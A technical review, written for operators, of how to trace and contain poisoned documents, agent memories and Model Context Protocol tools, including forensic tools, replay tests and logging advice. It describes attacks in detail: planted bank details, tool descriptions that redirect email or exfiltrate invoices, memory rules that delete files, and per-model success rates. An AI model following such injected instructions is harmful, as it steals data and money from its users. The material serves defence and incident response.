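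The method's precision could mislead an operator into deleting only the marked span. On the Norvale page, the first step would mask the four characters "7731", but the claims that Norvale has changed banks and that somebody has verified the change would remain. Cui and Liu present the span as evidence and leave removal as a separate decision. They tested masks only within the logged prompt, not after a fresh retrieval or a rebuilt index, and an edited page can rank differently from the original. An operator would do better to use the span to locate the tampering, remove the whole inserted passage, or the whole page if the thief wrote all of it, and then ask the question again from the start.

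### Removing an agent's poisoned memories

An agent's stored memories pose the same problem, except that an attacker may need nothing more than ordinary conversations to plant one. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from recorded harmful outputs and look for the set of memories S to remove from the store M so that as little harm as possible remains:

min over S of HarmAfter(M \ S)

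Like the objective for RAGForensics, this expression doesn't penalise the removal of harmless items. MemAudit ranks each memory m by combining two scores.

The first score comes from replay. MemAudit removes a memory m, lets the agent retrieve again, and calculates C(m) = h(before) − h(after), where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The second score measures how much m contradicts similar memories. It is A(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n), summed over the neighbouring memories n, where w measures contradiction and sim measures similarity. After putting both scores on a common scale, MemAudit ranks the memories by 0.6 C(m) + 0.4 A(m) and removes those at the top. It scores every memory before removing any, so that early deletions can't distort later scores.

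Tan and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, they planted instructions in a question-answering agent's memory to shift its multiple-choice answer whenever the word "food" appeared. In the second, planted memories steered a shopping agent from toothbrushes to a particular DenTek product, which counted as a success only if the agent bought it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, all now old.

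| Share of memories poisoned | Attack success after audit, questions | Attack success after audit, shopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | not tested | 0% |
| 20% | 0–10% | not tested |
| 24–25% | 40–70% | 80–87% |
| 50% | 90–100% | not tested |
| 63% | not tested | 97–100% |

Before the audit, the attacks succeeded 50% to 70% of the time on questions and 80% to 83% on shopping. Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference. With only one of the two scores, the attacks still succeeded 28% to 50% of the time. The 10% in the table is DeepSeek's result in the main comparison, but a second test at the same level of poisoning gave 0%.

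Both scores fail once poisoned memories are common. The replay score is a leave-one-out test, so it misses memories that duplicate each other's effect. Such memories are also consistent with one another, so they look less out of place. In these cases, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the store or cleaning all of it. An operator doesn't know the poisoned share in advance, but if the harm persists after an audit, poisoned memories may be too common to pick out individually.

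The results also depend on the weighting, since the attacks still succeeded 19% to 43% of the time at the other three weights tested. An operator could not know which weight suits a different store. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an audit may delete useful memories but don't report how many it deleted. If the store recorded whose conversation created each memory, the operator could more simply set aside every memory created in one user's sessions.

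### Why a low false positive rate can fail in a sweep

An operator who has found some planted pages may want to run the same detector over the whole collection. Suppose the detector catches every poisoned document but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. We can compare its results on a collection of 10,000 documents, five of them poisoned, with its results on a traced set of 20 documents, ten of them poisoned.

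| | Whole collection | Traced set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents | 9,995 | 10 |
| Expected false flags | 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 |
| Poisoned documents flagged | 5 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 5/205 ≈ 2% | 10/10.2 ≈ 98% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but nearly all its flags in the first are wrong because nearly every document it checks there is harmless. An operator could have staff review the 205 flagged documents, but deleting them automatically would remove about 40 harmless documents for each planted one. The harmless ones may well include genuine notices of changed bank details, which resemble the attack.

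The 2% figure probably won't apply to a sweep either, because methods such as RAGForensics need a reported wrong answer, which a sweep doesn't have. The harmless documents also differ, since a traced set contains only texts that resemble the question.

Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented published filters that screen texts when a question is asked, and found that error rates can change sharply. Two filters had thresholds meant to reject 1% of harmless texts, but one rejected 10.3% and the other 0.3%. Of the 21 published evaluations they reviewed, 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use. A filter called RAGuard missed 19% of one set of planted passages, but 76% after Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the target question from the start of each passage. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, likewise concludes that reported operating points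 rarely transfer to another setting.

A screening tool that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise too many for a large sweep to be workable. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on about 85 clean cases and 15 with various kinds of poison. It raised no false alarms, but with only 85 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. If that rate applied to documents, a sweep of 10,000 could produce about 350 false flags. The tool also found only 40% of the poisoned cases. In a separate test, it caught none of the cases in which the attacker had swapped only a name or number, as a thief would to change bank account details.

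Records of each document's origin reduce the number of documents to check. If the planted pages came from a directory that supplied 300 of the 10,000 documents, checking only those 300 at a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag about six, which staff could read in an afternoon.

### When several bad pages justify cutting the feed

Suppose the thief planted several pages this time. The operator traces the Norvale answer to a set of 20 texts, and the tracing method flags five of them. Those five include the set's only four pages from a trade directory whose listings anyone with an account can edit. The fifth is from Norvale's own website. If the method had flagged five texts at random, it would have included all four directory pages about once in a thousand traces (16 of the 15,504 possible groups of five).

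This is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors don't fall at random. Pages from one directory share a layout and stock phrases, so a method that wrongly flags one may flag them all. The operator should first confirm by telephone that account 7731 is false. If it is, the contributor and time records show how far to cut:

- If one account posted all four pages, the operator can remove that account's listings and keep the rest of the directory.
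- If the pages came from several accounts but all changed after 3 March, the operator can go back to the versions crawled before that date.
- If the crawler recorded neither contributors nor earlier versions, or if the directory itself seems to be compromised, the operator should cut the whole feed. Nobody can tell which of its other 296 pages the thief could have edited.

The four pages may also come from a single attack. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) treats pages copied from the same original as a single piece of support, however many there are. If all four listings repeat one false press release, removing the directory will leave copies on other websites in the collection. The operator should search for the claim elsewhere before reconnecting anything.

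With the directory gone, the assistant can still answer questions about payment limits from the policy collection, and about Norvale's products from Norvale's own pages. It can't answer "Which firms near the plant stock this valve?" if the directory was the only place that listed them. The operator can estimate the loss by rerunning last month's questions with the feed disconnected and the mail tool and payment agent switched off. Questions the assistant still answers, but from an older or poorer page, need as much attention as those it declines. Drafts and memories already based on the directory's pages need separate repair.

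### What a source or collection cut costs in answers

An operator who is reluctant to lose a feed might rank it lower instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source, such as 0.90 for government pages and 0.40 for user-generated ones. In a very small test, with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant texts among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted texts fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two questions. Planted texts with falsified source labels were harder to push down. In the Norvale case, the planted page could rank first even with a low weight if it is the only one that discusses Norvale's new bank.

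Hwang and colleagues go further and consult only a few of the most reliable sources that have relevant documents. They estimate a source's reliability by how often it agrees with the others. In their simulated data, however, losing a source does little harm to coverage. Each source has relevant documents for 60% of questions, and the tests use between four and nine sources. If the gaps are independent, removing one of nine sources lowers the share of questions that at least one source covers from 99.97% to 99.93%, and removing one of four lowers it from 97.4% to 93.6%. If a directory is the only place to find certain suppliers, removing it leaves no source for questions about them.

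He's thesis shows that the accuracy lost to quarantine can depend heavily on technical details. Blocking documents outside the approved list caused no measurable loss on clean questions in one configuration, but a variant that used the graph differently lost 32 percentage points. The lack of any loss when the amendment was blocked doesn't show that removing it is harmless, because its wording was still reaching the model. An operator can check for this by asking a question that only the removed material could answer and seeing whether the assistant still gives the answer.

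Nobody appears to have disconnected a whole poisoned collection from a working system and counted the lost answers. The closest evidence comes from an Icelandic information service about the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares a Google Gemini model's answers to 287 questions when it used the service's own vetted articles and when it used open web search. Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the answers from vetted articles. Of the 179 questions for which they reviewed both answers, the model answered 82 only with web search and 8 only with the vetted articles.

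The comparison gives only a rough idea of what a manufacturer would lose by falling back on material its own staff wrote. The vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so much of the gap reflects their age. The purchasing assistant's loss could be smaller overall but nearly total for questions about suppliers, which the policy collection doesn't cover. That loss may still be acceptable for a few days if several feeds are poisoned or the crawler kept no record of origins. The web answers also had a drawback, since reviewers objected to at least one cited source in 35% of them.

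How the assistant responds when it lacks evidence matters as much as how often it lacks it. In the Icelandic test, 87% of the failed answers from vetted articles included a statement that the material was insufficient, so a user could see the gap. Zhao and colleagues found worse behaviour in 48 invented cases where the retrieved texts were poisoned and lacked the decisive record. One published defence gave wrong answers in all 48 cases, and another gave wrong answers in 24 and declined to answer the rest. Evaluations should therefore report successful attacks, correct answers and refusals separately.

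Zhao and colleagues also let a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, make two further searches for a fact that would settle the conflict. It then answered 45 of the 48 correctly and declined the rest. With ordinary follow-up searches, the same model answered 38 correctly. But the missing record was always in the searchable collection. If the only accurate source for a supplier's details is in the quarantined feed, further searching won't find it, and a clerk will have to ask the supplier.

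## Case studies that find the entry point in logs and source code

After a real attack, the operator may not know which component to examine and may have only a log and the application's source code. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by staging attacks on working applications and then reconstructing the attacks. Such case studies can show that an attack can be reconstructed and which records are needed, but not how often reconstruction would fail.

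An agent's ordinary log describes its work in broad steps. The purchasing assistant's log might show that it planned a draft, searched the supplier collection at 10:14 and called the model. The program may contain several functions that read from that collection, and the log doesn't show which one ran or which file it opened. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, write that such details are missing because developers don't foresee which calls will matter in new kinds of attack, and because they may turn off detailed logging for speed or privacy.

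### The GPT-Researcher case

GPT-Researcher is an open-source application that gathers material on a question and writes a report. Cai and colleagues describe an incident in which a user complained that one report contained false information, although the application had completed other tasks correctly. The analyst had the report as a PDF, the log, the source code and the user's description of the setup, which drew on web pages and a local document collection.

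The model might have made the claim up, someone might have manipulated a web page, or someone might have poisoned the collection. The log listed the question, the research plan, the links to the web pages and the requests to the model. Cai and colleagues write that the log was enough to rule out the first two possibilities, but they don't explain how. The analyst could have reread the linked pages, but a list of requests seems weak evidence that the model didn't make the claim up.

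The analyst used the source code to find where the false text had entered. The code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside material. The analyst matched distinctive log lines, such as "Starting research for", to the statements that print them, then discarded calls on program paths that couldn't lead to those statements, which left 1,518 calls.

Checking even one of these calls takes several steps. The call that mattered was `loader.load()`, and it is hard to tell from the name what it loads. To see that it reads from the collection, the analyst has to find where the program defines `loader`, look up the classes for PDF, text and HTML files that it can refer to, and notice that the surrounding function is named `_load_document`. Repeating this for 1,518 calls would take hours.

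### How Origin narrows the search

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this work. It starts with static taint analysis, which examines source code without running it. The analysis marks the value that each candidate call returns and follows it through the program. If one line runs `text = loader.load()` and the next runs `prompt = question + text`, both `text` and `prompt` are marked as tainted. This shows where data could flow, while a provenance record shows where it did flow.

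For GPT-Researcher, the resulting graph has 7,284 variables, none of them labeled with a term such as "document collection". Origin therefore adds a second layer that groups functions by the kind of information source they access.

| Group | What its functions do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Receive input that the application didn't request | Taking the user's question |
| Planning and acting | Handle the model's output and contact outside sources | Scraping a web page, writing the PDF |
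| Recalling and reflecting | Read or write the application's own stores | Loading a document from the collection |
| Prompt assembly | Combine texts into a prompt | Joining the documents and the question |

A fifth group contains all other functions, such as those for error handling. To start the grouping, developers label once which functions touch external or internal sources. Origin then spreads these labels along the taint paths and applies nine rules. Under one rule, a function that only reads an internal source and assembles no prompt belongs to the recalling group. In GPT-Researcher, only 41 of 607 functions needed a label, but a developer would have to examine 353 to find them. A language model can draft the labels for a person to check. In a test with four participants, the drafts made labelling 15% to 75% faster, and the participants' answers were 89% to 100% correct.

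The analyst then solved the GPT-Researcher case with two queries:

1. The first query asked for functions on a path from the application's stores into a prompt, and from a prompt to an outside action. It returned 135 functions.
2. The false claim had appeared in a PDF, so the analyst filtered for function names containing "write" and chose the call that creates the PDF as the end of the path.
3. Of the eight functions in the recalling group, three loaded documents, either from a local disk, from cloud storage or from memory. The user had said that the collection was local, so the analyst chose `loader.load()` as the start.
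4. The second query asked for every path between those two points. It returned four, one of which matched the attack.

This identifies a line of code, but `loader.load()` reads every file in the local collection. The analyst could have named the poisoned file if the log had recorded its path, so the practical result was advice to the developers to log the path just before that call. The operator had learned from the log alone that the collection probably contained the poisoned file, and could have disconnected the collection before anyone opened the source code. To find the file, the operator would still need a method such as RAGForensics.

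### Eight incidents in five applications

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight incidents. The last column shows how much of the variable graph remained after the first query, with a range for incidents in which the analyst had to trace two stages of an attack.

| Application | Attack | Entry point found | Variables left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Injection in web content | Fetching a search result | 36% |
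| GPT-Researcher | Poisoned collection | Loading a document | 30% |
| Quivr, a chat assistant | Poisoned memory | Receiving a chat message | 6–8% |
| Quivr | Poisoned collection | Receiving a file upload | 11–16% |
| Quivr | Web page saved to a collection | Crawling the page | 6–19% |
| aider, a coding assistant | Injection in a code file | Reading the file | 34% |
| MetaGPT, a team of coding agents | Altered specification | Reading the specification | 20% |
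| SWE-agent, a coding agent | Injection in a GitHub issue | Fetching the issue | 10% |

The analyst found the right entry point every time, and the first query cut the number of variables in the graph by 64% to 94%. Nobody timed analysts with and without the tool, so the number of hours saved is unknown. Three existing code analysers, Joern, CodeQL and Pysa, succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, even though Cai and colleagues gave them the correct start and end points. They failed partly because they did not track text that the program wrote to a file or database and read back later.

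Investigators can also easily stop tracing too soon when the poison is in stored text. In Quivr's memory case, the first trace led from the bad answer to the table of past chats, where the poison was stored. A second trace found the attacker's chat message that had put it there. In the crawling case, the application had saved the page days before a question retrieved it. The analyst could connect the two stages because the log showed that both involved the same collection. An operator who stopped at the first trace might clean the collection but leave the crawler able to fetch the page again.

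In the MetaGPT incident, an architect agent wrote a specification, an attacker altered the file on disk, and an engineer agent followed the altered version. Quarantining the architect agent would have removed a harmless component and left the altered file in place.

Origin groups functions with precision and recall of only 70% to 88%. In the GPT-Researcher case, the first query listed 41 functions under prompt assembly, although the researchers' reference classification allows at most 22. These errors did no harm in that case. But Cai and colleagues advise analysts to look only at the groups named in the query, so an analyst could easily miss a loading function that Origin had put in the wrong group.

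Eight successes can't establish the tool's error rate. The researchers chose the applications and the attacks, so the cases aren't a random sample of incidents. Even if they were, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a tool that fails in about 31% of cases.

Origin also covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the main steps, which Cai and colleagues say includes most existing applications. It excludes agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, because the model chooses the next step while it runs and you can't tell from the code alone which tool brought in the text. Origin can also fail to trace the text when a framework such as LangChain selects the function to call.

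### Tracing agents that choose their own steps

Investigators of these agents need logs for information that the source code can't provide. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) compared disk images of a machine running OpenClaw before and after each action to see what traces remained. The session transcripts were the richest source because they record the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. As with replay, an investigator who repeats the attack may get a different record.

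*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) traces injections through logs of this kind. In its main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. An injection on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its working memory, while it continues the user's task. The call that clears the memory takes no parameters, so no shared data connects it to the earlier calls.

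AgentTracer starts from a suspicious tool call and keeps only the part of the log between that call and the nearest earlier user request. It links the calls in that part using the model's recorded reasons for making each one. It then compares each call's action, target and constraints with what the request allowed, and traces the unauthorised calls back to the tool call that fetched the injection. When Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 harmless tool calls, AgentTracer correctly identified the call that fetched the injection in 94% of cases.

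This is stronger evidence than eight case studies, but it covers a narrower problem. AgentTracer doesn't handle attacks that cause no tool call, such as a false statement in a chat. It also looks back only to the nearest request, so it would probably trace a poisoned memory to the step that read it rather than to the earlier session that stored it.

### Audit graphs and a poisoned memory

A chronological log doesn't link a memory saved on Monday to a tool call on Thursday. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, concludes that dependency analysis requires a graph. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose one called Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. The graph has two layers, one for what lasts between runs, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and one for what happens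 during a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Edges record relations such as "reads from", "writes to" and "invokes", and attributes record details such as the source of a text and whether the user confirmed an action.

In their worked case, which ran on OpenClaw with GPT-5, an attacker disguises a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent takes it for a user preference and saves it. In a later session, it retrieves the rule and runs the command, which deletes the folder. The audit can follow the graph backwards from the damage:

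deleted folder ← tool call ← current context ← memory entry ← memory write ← outside input

The tool worked as designed, so the memory entry belongs in quarantine, along with the source of the original input if it is still connected. Following the edges forward from the memory entry shows which other sessions read it and may need repair.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on four staged scenarios but do not report its rates of false positives or missed attacks. They had to add their own recording points to OpenClaw to capture how it built each prompt. They assume that nobody can tamper with the software that collects the records. If a framework does not expose its memory reads or prompt construction, the graph will have gaps.

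### When the injection misleads the record

A program can log which documents it put into a prompt. Working out which of them led to a decision takes interpretation, and a model doing that work also reads the injection. The planted Norvale page could also include a false statement that the user supplied account 7731, and the model might then record the user as the source.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, argue that no graph-building model can be made immune to injection. Their system, AuthGraph, compares the model's graph, which an injection may have corrupted, with a second graph. Another model builds the second graph from only the user's request and the list of tools, so injections in documents or tool replies can't reach that model.

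In AuthGraph's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains an injected instruction to use flight code EVIL-123. The second graph specifies that a flight code must come from the flight search. AuthGraph looks for EVIL-123 in the original text of the flight search results, finds only FL-456 and FL-789, and blocks the booking. It doesn't rely on the first graph to determine where the code came from.

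On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack fell from 79% to 76%. These figures cover blocking attacks as they happen, not how often an injection made the graph builder name a false source, so the claim that injections endanger provenance records is based more on argument than on measurement.

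Comparing with the original text has limits too. When AuthGraph finds no exact match, it uses a model to judge the text, and that model may also read the injection. The check also passes if the attacker has poisoned the approved source. For example, if the plan requires bank details to come from the supplier collection, the planted Norvale page meets the requirement. AgentTracer has a related weakness because it relies on reasoning from the model under attack. It assumes that attackers can't alter the log, but an injection might influence what the model writes there.

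An attacker may also change the log directly. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A common remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that the agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system that likewise doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. The manufacturer could compare the assistant's log with records from the document store and the mail server, which the assistant can't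 edit.

### What to log before an incident

| Event | Fields to record | Why an investigator needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a document or memory | Collection, item identifier or file path, content hash, calling function | GPT-Researcher's log showed no file path. |
| Writing to a collection or memory | Item identifier, session, time, identifiers and hashes of the source texts | Quivr stored the poison days before using it. |
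| Calling the model | User's request, full prompt, identifiers of the texts in it | Agent-BOM needed extra recording points for this. |
| Calling a tool | Tool, parameters, the source of each parameter, full reply | The false flight code came from a hotel search. |
| Passing work between agents | Sender, receiver, hash of the message or file | MetaGPT's specification changed between two agents. |
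| Shortening the context | What the agent kept and dropped, location and hash of the full transcript | A summary can drop a user's instruction. |

In the last row, from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reads a long web page containing an injection. The page's length makes the agent summarise its context, and the summary drops a restriction the user had set. Content from the page then enters memory, and the agent takes the prohibited action in a later session. Without a record of the summary, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had disobeyed the restriction or no longer had it.

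The same paper recommends storing most of this as identifiers and hashes, with a pointer to the full content elsewhere. This saves space, but the pointers only work if the operator keeps the content for as long as the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the links between records take the most resources to store and search. Logs can also contain private data, so the operator has to restrict who can read them.

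Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to a temporary directory. Many systems empty that directory on restart, so rebooting the machine to contain an attack could erase the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software in a multi-agent system responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. The manufacturer could test its logs by picking an old payment draft and trying to list every document, tool reply and summary that the assistant read before writing it.

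## Surveys and tests of tool servers, and how a bad tool is isolated

A log of tool calls may not show which tool carried an injection, because a tool's description can steer the model even if the model never calls that tool. Most research on this problem concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. Under MCP, a tool server offers one or more tools. The host, the application that runs the model, collects the names, descriptions and parameters of every server's tools into one list, and the model reads the whole list before picking a tool.

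Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, demonstrated the effect with a tool that adds two numbers. Its description also included the false claim that the real recipient of any email was an attacker's address. When a user asked for an email to somebody else, most of the host and model combinations they tested sent it to the attacker. Because the log of such a session contains only one call, to a legitimate mail tool, an operator who relied on the log would disconnect the mail tool and leave the addition tool connected.

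An injection can also arrive in what a tool returns. In another of Li and Gao's tests, a tool designed to fail returned an error message about a missing parameter, which led the model to read a private file and send its contents to the tool. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack through a search tool that isn't malicious but returns a social media post containing hidden instructions. The model then reads a configuration file with a second tool and emails it to the attacker with a third. Disconnecting the search tool would stop this attack, but the post would still be online, and any other tool that reads the site could return it.

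Security researchers call a malicious change to a tool after its approval a rug pull. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who offer a useful tool, wait for people to install it, and then rewrite its description remotely. Automatic updates make this easier. Li and Gao note that a common command for starting a tool server fetches the newest version on every run if the user specifies "latest".

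The model's output may not show which server's tool actually ran. When two servers offered tools with the same name, the coding assistant Cursor always ran the tool listed first, whichever one the model had chosen. An investigator therefore needs the host's record of which tool it ran as well as the model's output.

### An invoice checker that changes after approval

In 2026, Microsoft published an attack pattern that resembles the Norvale case. The illustrative example combines techniques that Microsoft says appeared that year in attacks on a growing range of business agents, and it names no affected organisation. In it, a finance team has an agent that helps analysts with supplier invoices. The agent uses a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook mail connector and an outside firm's server that checks bank details. The team approved the outside server without a separate security review.

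1. A developer updates the checking server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but its description now contains a hidden instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The new description takes effect at once, because the agent's configuration doesn't require anyone to approve such changes.
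3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the server as an extra parameter.
4. The server returns a plausible "validated" result and passes the summary to the attacker.

The analyst sees a normal answer, and each of the agent's actions is within its permissions. An investigator might first suspect the supplier database, since the stolen data came from there. The extra parameter in the call to the checking server is a better clue. To find out why the agent added it, the investigator has to compare the tool's current description with the one the team approved. If nobody saved the approved version, the only other source may be the server's owner, who may be the attacker.

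### How often models follow a poisoned description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions alongside 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. In each test, they showed a model one server's real tools plus one poisoned tool, gave it an ordinary request, and recorded which calls it proposed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the real tools, so the poisoned tool never had to run. They report 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

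| Type of attack | Example | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool offers | A clock tool's description tells the model to read a private key first. | 36.7% |
| The user asks for something else, and the model takes an extra action | A "security check" tool's description tells the model to read a private key before any file operation. | 26.7% |
| The user asks for something else, and the model changes a detail | A description tells the model to replace the recipient of every email. | 46.7% |

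An attack that replaces Norvale's account number would belong in the last row. Wang and colleagues suggest that such changes are harder for the model to notice because it is still doing roughly what the user asked.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode switched off had the lowest, at 5.1%. Explicit refusals were very rare, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, so the log would have shown the name of the tool responsible.

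Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their data support this better for reasoning than for model size. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, including from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion model, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion model. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

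Li and Gao tested whole applications rather than models alone, using four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each attack five times per combination. Across all combinations, poisoned descriptions worked in an average of 75% of runs and poisoned error messages in 88%. They meant these runs to show that the attacks are feasible, not to estimate a general success rate. Gemini sometimes followed an attack's instructions even after identifying them as abnormal in its displayed reasoning.

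### Few suspicious descriptions in public registries

These success rates apply only after somebody has connected a poisoned tool. To see how common such tools are, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in mid-2025 and scanned the code of those listed in four of the registries. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, including six on the registry mcp.so. Four of those six were demonstrations, and the other two seem to have been careless rather than malicious. Their descriptions included instructions to use another tool by name, which could cause errors if a second server offered a tool with the same name. By comparison, 833 servers had exploitable flaws in their code.

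The scan could easily have missed attacks, though, because it looked for phrases similar to "ignore previous instruction" and labels such as "important". In the MCPTox tests, adding such wording raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, so an attacker can do nearly as well without it. An instruction that reads like a business rule, such as the fraud check in Microsoft's example, would probably pass the scan. The scan also couldn't identify a server that was harmless in mid-2025 and changed later.

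*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with its scanner reporting tool poisoning in 47 (11%) of the 414 servers it audited, all of which were reachable over the internet in July 2026. A scanner's finding isn't a confirmed attack, and Li and Gao scanned different servers, so the two figures can't show whether poisoning has become more common. *Exposed by Design* also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were missing from the next, three days later, so an operator who waits to copy a suspect server's description may find the server gone.

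Zhao and colleagues counted tools that an attacker could exploit through returned data, whether or not anyone had tampered with the tools. Of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, 1,062 (8.7%) could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. Most of these tools are presumably legitimate, and many agents need them, so an operator can't ban them all.

Outsiders may also be able to take over an honest server. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites a survey in which 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers had no authentication. Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published on mcp.so, five of them still valid. Anyone who copied a valid token could have rewritten the tool descriptions in its owner's public repositories.

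A company can use the survey figures to decide how carefully to vet a new tool, but they are little help in identifying which connected tool caused a bad call.

### Replaying a session with one tool missing

An operator can look for the responsible tool by replaying the model's decision with one tool's description removed. *PRISM* (2026) makes a similar comparison to decide which tools an agent can do without. It resets a sandbox before each run and estimates a tool's effect as

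P(outcome | the tool's description is present) − P(outcome | the tool's description is absent)

In *PRISM* the outcome is a completed task, whereas an investigator would count bad calls. This use of tool removal appears to be untested, so the following steps are an adaptation:

1. Find the first call that departs from the user's request, and restore everything the model had read just before it made that call.
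2. Replace the real tools with stand-ins that record each call but do nothing.
3. Run this one decision 20 times with the full tool list, and count the bad calls.
4. Remove one tool's description, leave everything else unchanged, and run the decision again at least ten times.
5. Put the description back and repeat the test with the next tool.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to improve how agents manage their context, likewise keeps the earlier steps fixed. It warns that a full rerun is expensive and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes checking the restored session by executing every recorded action again and confirming that each result matches the original byte for byte. This works in a fixed test environment, but for a live website or mailbox, the operator would have to supply the recorded replies instead.

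Suppose the bad call occurs in 60% of runs with the full tool list. If removing a tool has no effect, the chance of ten clean runs in a row without it is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.0001. Ten clean runs are therefore strong evidence that the removed tool matters, provided the runs are independent. If the bad call is rarer, the operator needs more runs.

| Share of runs with the bad call | Chance of ten clean runs if the removed tool has no effect | Clean runs needed to bring that chance below 0.001 |
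|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0001 | 8 |
| 36.5% (the MCPTox average) | 0.01 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 31 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 135 |

The risk of blaming a harmless tool also grows with the number of tools tested. At a rate of 36.5%, an operator who tests 20 harmless tools with ten runs each has about a one in five chance of blaming at least one.

Removing a tool and getting a clean result can also lead the operator to blame the tool that acts instead of the one that carries the injection. Without the mail tool, the model can't send a bad email, so every run will be clean. To avoid this, the operator can keep the tool available but replace its description with a plain one written by staff. If the bad emails continue when the mail tool has a plain description but stop when the bank-detail checker has one, the checker's description carried the injection.

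These tests will not find an injection in a tool's reply, because the restored session includes that reply. To find it, the operator has to run a second set of tests that blank out one earlier reply at a time. If the model's own earlier messages also repeat the injection, the replay has to start further back.

### Two poisoned tools that mask each other

Removing one tool at a time is a leave-one-out test, so it can miss duplicates among tools as it does among documents. An attacker who controls two tools can put the same instruction in both descriptions, or split it between them. In the invented figures below, each duplicate causes the bad call in 60% of runs, independently of the other.

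| Poisoned descriptions present | Bad calls if either one is enough | Bad calls if only both together work |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84% | 60% |
| B only | 60% | 0% |
| A only | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

When tools A and B contain duplicate instructions, removing A lowers the rate of bad calls from 84% to 60%. An operator would need around 50 runs of each version to detect that difference reliably, and someone waiting for ten clean runs would conclude that A was harmless. Here it is more useful to start with plain descriptions for every tool and restore one original at a time, because A and B then each produce the bad call on their own. This test misses an instruction split between tools, which the removal test catches, so it makes sense to run both.

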